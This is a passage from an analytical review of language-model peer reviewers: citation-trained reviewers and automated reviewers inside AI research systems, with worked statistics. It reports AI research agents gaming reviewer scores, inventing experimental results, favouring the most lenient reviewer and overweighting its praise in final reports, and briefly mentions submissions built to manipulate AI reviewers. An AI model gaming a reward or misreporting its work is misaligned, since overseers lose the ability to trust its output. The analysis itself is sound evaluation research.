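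Citation counts can also miss whether a paper displaces the research it built on, which is an important kind of significance. A disruption index measures this on a scale from 1, for papers that later work cites in place of that earlier research, to −1, for papers that later work cites together with it. The index had a correlation of −0.09 with human scores and −0.21 with gpt-oss-120b's scores. The model, which was better at predicting citations, therefore scored disruptive papers lower relative to other papers than the reviewers did. Akella and colleagues suggest that citations may favor incremental work in active subfields.

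Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers in which the mean review score had no correlation with a different measure of disruption (−0.003). In the same research, GPT-4o-mini rated papers' potential for disruption, and its ratings identified the 2% most cited within ICLR slightly worse than chance (AUC 0.424).

### ReviewGuard

If reviewers' scores forecast citations poorly, a model can be trained on citations instead. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on OpenReview reviews from a collection of 20,861 papers to produce what they call the Expert model. They then used 5,567 accepted papers with known citation counts for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

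For each paper, the model writes four reviews, each with a rating r from 1 to 10. A program converts the paper's citation count c to the same scale and calculates a reward:

ĉ = min(10, c/5)

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − ĉ| + B,

where B is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7, and 0 otherwise.

Take a paper with 200 citations. Its ĉ is 10, because the scale stops at 50 citations. If the four reviews rate it 5, 6, 7 and 8, the rewards are:

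| Rating | Calculation | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − 1.8 × 5 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| 6 | 10 − 1.8 × 4 | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| 7 | 10 − 1.8 × 3 + 4 | 8.6 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 10 − 1.8 × 2 + 4 | 10.4 | +1.2 |

The last column shows how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the mean, where the mean is 5.7 and the standard deviation is 3.9. Training makes the two reviews with positive values more likely and the other two less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to the Expert.

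The reward does not measure the quality of the written criticism. It also does not adjust for subfield, as Rasool and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can earn high rewards by learning which topics attract citations.

ReviewGuard was tested on papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. On the 1,000 most cited of these, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 for the Expert and 0.492 for the original human reviewers. ReviewGuard rated 10.2% of the highly cited papers 7 or higher, while the human reviewers rated 1.8% that high.

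The human figure is hard to reconcile with the ratings themselves. Rasool and colleagues sorted the 1,000 papers by citations into ten groups of 100. These are the average ratings for five of the groups:

| Citation rank | Average citations | Human | Expert | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 214.0 | 5.32 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| 101–200 | 46.7 | 5.14 | 5.78 | 6.35 |
| 401–500 | 15.0 | 5.25 | 5.72 | 6.08 |
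| 501–600 | 12.1 | 4.69 | 5.41 | 5.89 |
| 901–1,000 | 5.8 | 5.06 | 4.98 | 5.37 |

ReviewGuard's ratings fall steadily with citations, but the human ratings barely change. If the human ratings of individual papers had a standard deviation of half a point, the ten group averages would imply a correlation of only about 0.1. A correlation of 0.492 would require a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is less than the variation among the group averages alone. The true human correlation on these papers is therefore probably far below 0.492. That would make ReviewGuard's lead larger, but it also raises doubts about the other calculations.

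The definition of a highly cited paper is also inconsistent. Rasool and colleagues describe the group as the top 12% of the rejected-then-published papers, with at least 120 citations each. The top 12% of these 2,365 papers would be about 284 papers, but those ranked 101st to 200th average only 47 citations.

The choice of papers also puts the human reviewers at a disadvantage. Every paper in the test had been rejected, largely because of its human scores, so those scores cover a narrow range and few can be as high as 7. The papers were not selected by ReviewGuard's ratings. Those ratings were also 0.97 points higher than the human ones on average, which would put more papers above 7 even if the model ranked them no better than the reviewers did.

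Selecting the 1,000 most cited papers also removes false positives, the papers that ReviewGuard praised but nobody cited. On all 2,365 papers, the correlation drops to 0.612. An editor would face an even harder task, since those 2,365 are only 23% of the rejected papers in the collection, and the rest have no known later publication.

ReviewGuard's advantage is smaller on accepted papers. For the 1,000 most cited, its correlation was 0.427, compared with 0.18 for the human reviewers. These papers seem to come from the same 5,567 used for the citation rewards, so the model may have been trained on their citation counts. In a comparison with other systems, ReviewGuard's correlation is again 0.776, although Rasool and colleagues say this comparison used accepted papers. DeepSeek-R1, a general model without the citation training, reached 0.748.

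Qwen2-7B's original training data could account for some of these results. Rasool and colleagues made sure that none of the 1,000 rejected papers were in the Expert's fine-tuning data, but they didn't control what the base model had been trained on before that. Qwen2 came out in 2024, and most of the papers they present as successes were submitted to ICLR 2024 during 2023. One is MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text, which has 1,618 citations. The original training data could have included such papers or discussions of them.

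Nearly all the successes also concern large language models or models that combine language with images, which were attracting intense interest at the time. A useful baseline would be a simple predictor that uses a paper's topic and little else. Rasool and colleagues leave a comparison with a simple citation predictor to future work. Hoepner and colleagues built one for papers on language processing. Its predictions had a rank correlation with citations per month of 0.498 when it was given only the title and abstract, and 0.366 when it was given a statement of the research hypothesis. These numbers are not directly comparable with ReviewGuard's because the papers are different, but they show how well a predictor can do without the full text.

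### A judge trained on matched pairs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, designed their training data in a way that dealt with several of these problems. They built 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one paper. The reward is 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

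In the tests, the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. These are the results for the version built on Qwen3-30B:

| Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
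| Altmetric scores (online attention) | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Part of the gain may come from more consistent answers, because a model fails a pair if it changes its choice when the pair's order changes. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the first test without this training.

The improvement persisted on papers published after the base model's release, so memory can't explain all of it. Training also raised the two Qwen3 models' accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Author fame and broad topic therefore don't fully explain the improvement either. This is stronger evidence than ReviewGuard's that a model can learn to forecast citations.

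An accuracy above 80% overstates how well the judge would rank ordinary submissions, because pairs with a large gap in citations are easier to order than random pairs. Huang and Zhou found a similar effect with review scores. GPT-4o-mini's Elo ratings ordered 64.5% of all pairs correctly, but more than 75% of pairs whose scores were at least four points apart.

The ICLR result bears directly on premise 1 because a judge trained only on citations also learned to pick the papers that reviewers preferred. Citations and review scores must therefore share something visible in an abstract. That may be importance, but the judge also got better at predicting online attention, which suggests that it partly learned how appealing a paper sounds. To separate importance from appeal, one could give the judge confident and cautious versions of the same abstract and see whether its choice changes.

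### Premise 1 on the two accounts

Premise 1 has weak support on the forecast account. The estimated correlations for all submissions range from 0.10 to 0.35, so higher-scoring papers tend to get more use. Some of the weakness comes from disagreement among reviewers. Dividing a correlation of 0.35 for the published mean scores by the noise ceiling of 0.81 gives about 0.43 for the opinion that reviewers share. Even this shared opinion would account for only about 18% of the variation in citations (0.43²). Reviewer error doesn't explain all of the rest, because fame, fashion and publicity also affect citations.

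A model that learned only the reviewers' shared opinion would therefore predict citations better than their published scores do (0.43 versus 0.35), even with no information about significance beyond what the reviewers had.

Among accepted papers, review scores predict citations even more weakly, with correlations of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 in ordinary samples. The scores, and therefore a model that matches them, can give a conference some help in screening out weak submissions, but very little in finding the most important papers among the good ones.

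On the value account, citations can't settle whether the scores measure significance, because a paper's use and its value can differ. The low correlations therefore don't refute premise 1, and a high correlation wouldn't have established it.

Training on citations doesn't avoid the problem, because the model is rewarded for rating a convenient dataset above a deep proof that few people need. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive, so judging impact means forecasting citations by definition. They accept that scientific taste may involve more than this.

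## Automated reviewers inside automated research systems

An automated reviewer usually scores papers that people wrote for other people. In an automated research system, a language model also writes the papers, and its developers use the scores to judge or improve it. A feature only weakly related to quality, which does little harm when scoring ordinary submissions, can dominate the scores in such a system because the model can add as much of it as the reviewer rewards.

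### Measuring, choosing and rewarding

Developers use automated reviewers to measure how good a research system's papers are, choose among its drafts, and provide the reward for training it.

Comparing research systems demands the least of an automated reviewer. Random errors cancel out over many papers, and a reviewer that is equally lenient towards two systems can still compare them. It misleads only if it favours one system's papers for something other than merit. Choosing between drafts of one project demands more, because the drafts differ little in merit and the winner is often the one that the reviewer overrates most. Training a writing model on the reviewer's scores demands the most, because it pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, which can lead to papers unlike any on which researchers have tested the reviewer.

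Suppose that a score is simply merit plus style. Among ordinary submissions, merit has a standard deviation of 1 point and style has one of 0.3. The score then correlates with merit at 1/√(1² + 0.3²) = 0.96, which is excellent for measuring. Now a system writes 20 drafts about the same experiments. Style still varies by 0.3, but merit varies by only 0.1, because changing it would take new research. The scores of the drafts have a standard deviation of

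√(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316.

The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores 1.87 × 0.316 = 0.59 points more than the average draft. Merit accounts for 0.1²/0.316² = 10% of the variance and therefore 10% of the gain, so the winner is 0.06 points better in merit and 0.53 points better in style.

Training repeats the selection. If each round starts from the previous round's winning draft and the new drafts vary as much as before, five rounds raise the score by 2.95 points and merit by 0.3. How much of the gain is merit depends on what the system can change. If it can run new experiments, so that merit also varies by 0.3, half the gain is merit.

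### The AI Scientist's scaling claim

Yamada and colleagues report that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer language models and with more computing power. They measured both improvements using scores from their own automated reviewer.

For the first finding, the team ran the system with 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each data point is the average score of three or six papers based on three ideas. Scores rose with the model's release date (p < 0.00001), and the team infers that future versions will be substantially more capable.

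Newer models also write more polished prose, and no human panel graded these papers to separate the two effects. The team did read papers from four older models. It thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were the best, followed by GPT-4o's, and ranked Llama 3.1 last overall. The reviewer's average scores match the first and last places in all three research topics, but put DeepSeek Coder ahead of GPT-4o in two of them. This informal check is stronger evidence that the reviewer can detect large differences between models than that it can detect small ones.

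For the second finding, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4 a budget of 4, 8, 16 or 32 experiment attempts. It produced six papers at each budget, and the reviewer scored each paper five times. The error bars are calculated as if these 30 scores were independent, but five reviews of one paper provide little information about how much papers differ. If most of the variation lies between papers, the error bars are too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

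Half of each budget went to ablations, so a larger budget gave the system more ablations to report. The scores would rise whether the extra ablations improved the research or only met a convention that the reviewer rewards.

Yamada and colleagues also examined one paper closely. It proposed a way for a type of model used to generate images to balance global structure against local detail, and tested it on simple two-dimensional data. The automated reviewer raised valid concerns, including the simplicity of the data. But the team thought the paper's explanation for its success might be wrong. They also thought that finding the paper's real shortcomings took specialist knowledge, and the reviewer identified them only partly.

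### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One paper, about a failed attempt to help neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

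The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would receive about two acceptances on average, and at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Three papers well below the workshop's usual standard could therefore still have produced one acceptance.

The three papers were not typical of the system's output. The team had narrowed 161 ideas to three and then picked the papers from 37 write-ups, checking for fit with the workshop, working code and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues reply that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to pick these three out from the others.

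The team judged that one of its three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The automated reviewer agreed. It rejected all three under its usual instructions and, under its workshop instructions, accepted only the paper the workshop had accepted. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed about the main conference, and picking one paper at random would match the workshop's choice a third of the time.

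Human scores are an imperfect standard here as well. When the team inspected the successful paper's code, it found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which undermines a test of generalisation. Nobody could have discovered this from the manuscript alone. The team also noted that the text might lead readers to think the method acted on the network's hidden states, its internal memory, rather than on the inputs. The workshop reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake in describing the method.

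### Papers with invented results

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a publication cycle in which language models both write and review papers. A research agent wrote a paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics. The agent searched the literature, developed an idea and planned experiments, but it predicted the results instead of running the experiments to keep the simulation affordable.

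A review agent based on DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three reviews of each paper, simulated the authors' replies and the later stages of reviewing, and accepted the paper if its average score was at least 6. The team had first tested the agent on 100 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. It predicted 73.7% of the decisions correctly, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. That sample included no papers with human scores between 4 and 6, which are the hardest to classify.

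| | Human-written papers | Machine-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score in a pair with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the gap in acceptance is wide because many papers score close to 6 and the threshold lies between the two averages. The preference for machine-written papers also appeared when the team used GPT-4o, Qwen3 or a small Gemini 2.5 model as the reviewer.

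To check whether the machine-written papers were better, annotators compared the 15 pairs in which the review agent's scores gave those papers the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. These percentages fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, a difference that could easily be chance, so the check doesn't establish that people prefer the human-written papers. It does contradict the review agent, which favoured the machine-written paper in all 15 pairs. But the choice of pairs probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the agent's errors are likely to be largest where the lead is largest.

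The invented results are a more serious problem than the annotators' preferences. An empirical paper without experiments provides no evidence for its claims, however plausible its tables look. If developers trained a research system on these scores, running an experiment would raise its score only if the real result looked better than an invented one.

Papers with scores below 6 went through up to five rounds of revision. In the first round, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written ones. Part of this increase is probably chance, since papers were selected for revision because their scores were low. But annotators found improvements on 81 of the 174 criticisms that rewriting could address. Another 56 criticisms required more than rewriting.

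The agent had accepted every machine-written paper after two rounds of revision, but 5% of the human-written papers still had not passed after five. ICLR's human reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one of them. Li, Gu and colleagues found that low-scoring human-written papers were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. This correlation may have other causes, but a system that follows such scores could gradually produce less research on those subjects.

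### Training and revising against a reviewer

*CycleResearcher* (2024) used scores from a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, to train the model that writes the papers. According to Vats and colleagues, the scores determine which paper in a pair counts as better. Training makes the writing model more likely to produce the preferred paper and less likely to produce the other, and the process repeats over several rounds. The system doesn't run new experiments while it refines a paper, so it has limited means of improving the paper's merit.

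To check whether the writer was exploiting the reviewer, the developers trained a second reviewer on separate data and had it score the papers. Its average score differed from the first reviewer's by only 0.14 points, and its acceptance rate by 2.42%. The developers concluded that the system had acquired genuine research abilities, but called for continued vigilance.

This check can detect only some forms of exploitation. Suppose the two reviewers' scores are

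first score = merit + shared taste + first reviewer's quirks

second score = merit + shared taste + second reviewer's quirks.

If the writer learns to exploit the first reviewer's quirks, the second reviewer's scores will be lower. But both reviewers learned from human reviews of papers, so they may reward the same conventions, and exploiting those conventions will raise both scores. A small gap between the scores is therefore evidence against narrow overfitting, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from merit.

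AppliedScientist, a system by Vats and colleagues, starts from an existing paper and its code, runs new experiments and revises the manuscript while keeping the main contribution fixed. The team tested it on 25 rejected and five borderline accepted ICLR papers. The original human reviews guided the first revision, and an automated reviewer guided the next four. This reviewer was given only the current manuscript, not earlier versions or scores. A separate system, the Stanford reviewer, also scored every version, but the research agent never received its reviews.

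| | Guiding reviewer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before revision | 5.37 | 5.50 |
| Average for each paper's best revision | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Gain | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Papers scoring at least 6 before revision | 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Papers scoring at least 6 at their best revision | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The gain could be smaller under the Stanford reviewer because the revisions were partly fitted to what the guiding reviewer scores highly, or because the Stanford reviewer uses a narrower range of scores.

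Choosing the best of five revisions inflates both gains. Even if all five are equally good, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the tests of confident wording, current models' scores often varied by about 0.5 points between reviews of the same text. With that much noise, the best of five revisions would appear to gain about 0.58 points on average even if none of them improved the paper.

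Two other results suggest that part of the improvement is real. Scores from both reviewers tended to rise from round to round, which picking the best version can't explain. Papers also improved much less when the agent received the same fixed prompt in every round instead of new reviews. However, that comparison used only the guiding reviewer's scores, so part of the difference may come from the agent fitting its papers to that reviewer.

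The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only two of 18 in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. This is partly because the agent was instructed to leave a problem unresolved if fixing it would change the main contribution, and partly because better experiments cannot make an idea more novel.

One strength of the guiding reviewer was that more evidence and better writing did not make it drop its objections to the ideas. In the final reviews, 17 of these objections remained across 13 papers, and 14 of the objections named specific earlier work. The team looked up all 23 papers cited in those 14 objections and found that each existed and supported the objection.

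But every paper's best revision received an overall score of at least 6. The reviewer could criticize a paper's novelty and still give it an accepting score for its execution. Human reviewers may weigh the two in the same way. But a system optimizing for the overall score can add experiments to a minor idea more easily than it can find an important one.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) also feeds a reviewer's comments back into the research, but only while the system is testing specific hypotheses. The reviewer comments on novelty, rigour and direction. The developers leave it out of exploratory rounds so that the system can explore the data without criticism. At the start of each run, a language model writes reviewing instructions for the task, such as emphasising causal rigour in epidemiology. This avoids applying a single standard to every field, but it means that the reviewing criteria also come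 from a language model.

### A conference with machine authors and reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

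| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers had calibrated the reviewers on ICLR 2022 and 2025 papers, adjusting the shared instructions to maximise correlation with human scores. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so this couldn't ensure that the models used the same part of the scale. An average distance of 2.73 is more than half the scale and would have let Gemini's scores raise weak papers above the threshold.

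The human experts' average score isn't published, but Gemini's distance from it allows a rough estimate. If Gemini nearly always scored the 79 papers higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most 6 − 2.73 = 3.27. The models' combined average for these papers was at least 4. A drop from the models' scores to the experts' is typical when a noisy reviewer selects the papers. No human expert read the other 174 papers, so the number of good papers the models rejected is unknown.

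The models found real faults. One flagged a statistic that a paper gave as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three flagged a mismatch between another paper's abstract and its content. But Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones. Bianchi and colleagues add that human reviewers found some of the research technically correct but uncreative.

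A separate check flagged at least one reference as doubtful in more than half of the submissions. Another found two papers with content meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Both checks looked for problems the organisers had foreseen, but a model that learns from a reviewer's scores may find weaknesses in the reviewer that nobody thought to check for.

### Grading by the people who asked the question

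Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, replace both automated and blind human review with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

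One objection to blind review of machine-written papers is that a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Another is that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may fail to establish whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

The team applied the method to two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when tabular data no longer resemble what a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated each 2 out of 4 for significance. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, but found the choice of data and experiments poor and the writing hard to follow.

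The agents also had access to automated reviews while they worked, so the study is a small test of how well automated reviewers guide research. One reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But it was milder than the experts, usually giving a weak reject, and it listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One expert observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

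Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether this reviewer recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were poor. Having it also review good papers on the same questions, such as Kirgis and colleagues' own, would help to distinguish the two.

The Stanford reviewer, which served as the independent judge of AppliedScientist, was the most lenient of the external tools available to the agents. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave those recommendations too much weight in their final reports. An agent with several reviewers to choose from can rely on the most favourable one. The Stanford reviewer's leniency also makes it less impressive that 19 AppliedScientist papers reached a 6 with that reviewer, but leniency doesn't explain why later revisions scored higher than earlier ones.

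Author grading has its own biases, since the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. A second run on the question about tabular data, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system, showed many of the same failures, so those are not limited to one model. The team has released the expert reviews and as much of the agents' work as it could without disclosing the paper that is still unpublished.

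### The reward and premise 4

The practical case for automated reviewers is strong. Shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for each paper, while an automated review can cost less than a dollar. Yamada and colleagues were able to get five reviews of each paper in their test of computing power, which few human panels would agree to provide. A model can also review every version of a paper under the same instructions and with no memory of the previous version, so a weak first draft doesn't bias its review of the second. Its suggestions can be useful even if some are wrong, because the research agent or a person can check each one before acting on it.

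A reviewer used as a reward has to meet a stricter standard, because it must accurately score the papers a system would write after many rounds of optimizing for that reward. Those papers may look very different from the ones the system writes now, so agreement with human scores on past ICLR submissions can't establish that the reviewer meets this standard. Vats and colleagues compare the reviewer in their revision loop to a reward model, and warn that even a capable research agent can optimize for the wrong goal if the reviewer is unreliable.

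Two proposed remedies would narrow the problem, though neither would help the reviewer judge whether a research question was worth asking. *CycleResearcher* suggests using several reward models at once, or adversarial training, which here would mean training the reviewer on papers designed to fool it. Using several models helps to the extent that their errors differ. Yamada and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer the experiment logs as well as the manuscript. The logs could expose invented results, and a reviewer that also saw the code might have caught the overlap between training and test data in the workshop paper.

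Premise 4 holds that a model's scores depend on what makes research significant, even for papers unlike those used to test the model. Machine-written papers are a natural test of this premise, and the evidence from them counts against it. A reviewer with moderate agreement on human-written papers preferred papers with invented results, and Gemini overrated the papers at Agents4Science despite being calibrated on ICLR submissions. The results from AppliedScientist are better, but they mostly concern execution.

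If a reviewer is used only for measurement, premise 4 has to hold for the papers that current systems write, and researchers can check this by having people grade a sample. If the reviewer also provides the training reward, the premise must hold for papers that the reward has shaped as well. Researchers could test this by mixing papers from before and after training and asking experts to rate their significance without knowing which are which. If the reviewer's scores rose by a point and the experts' ratings stayed level, the system would have learned to raise its scores without writing more significant papers. CycleResearcher made a similar comparison, but used a second model instead of experts.
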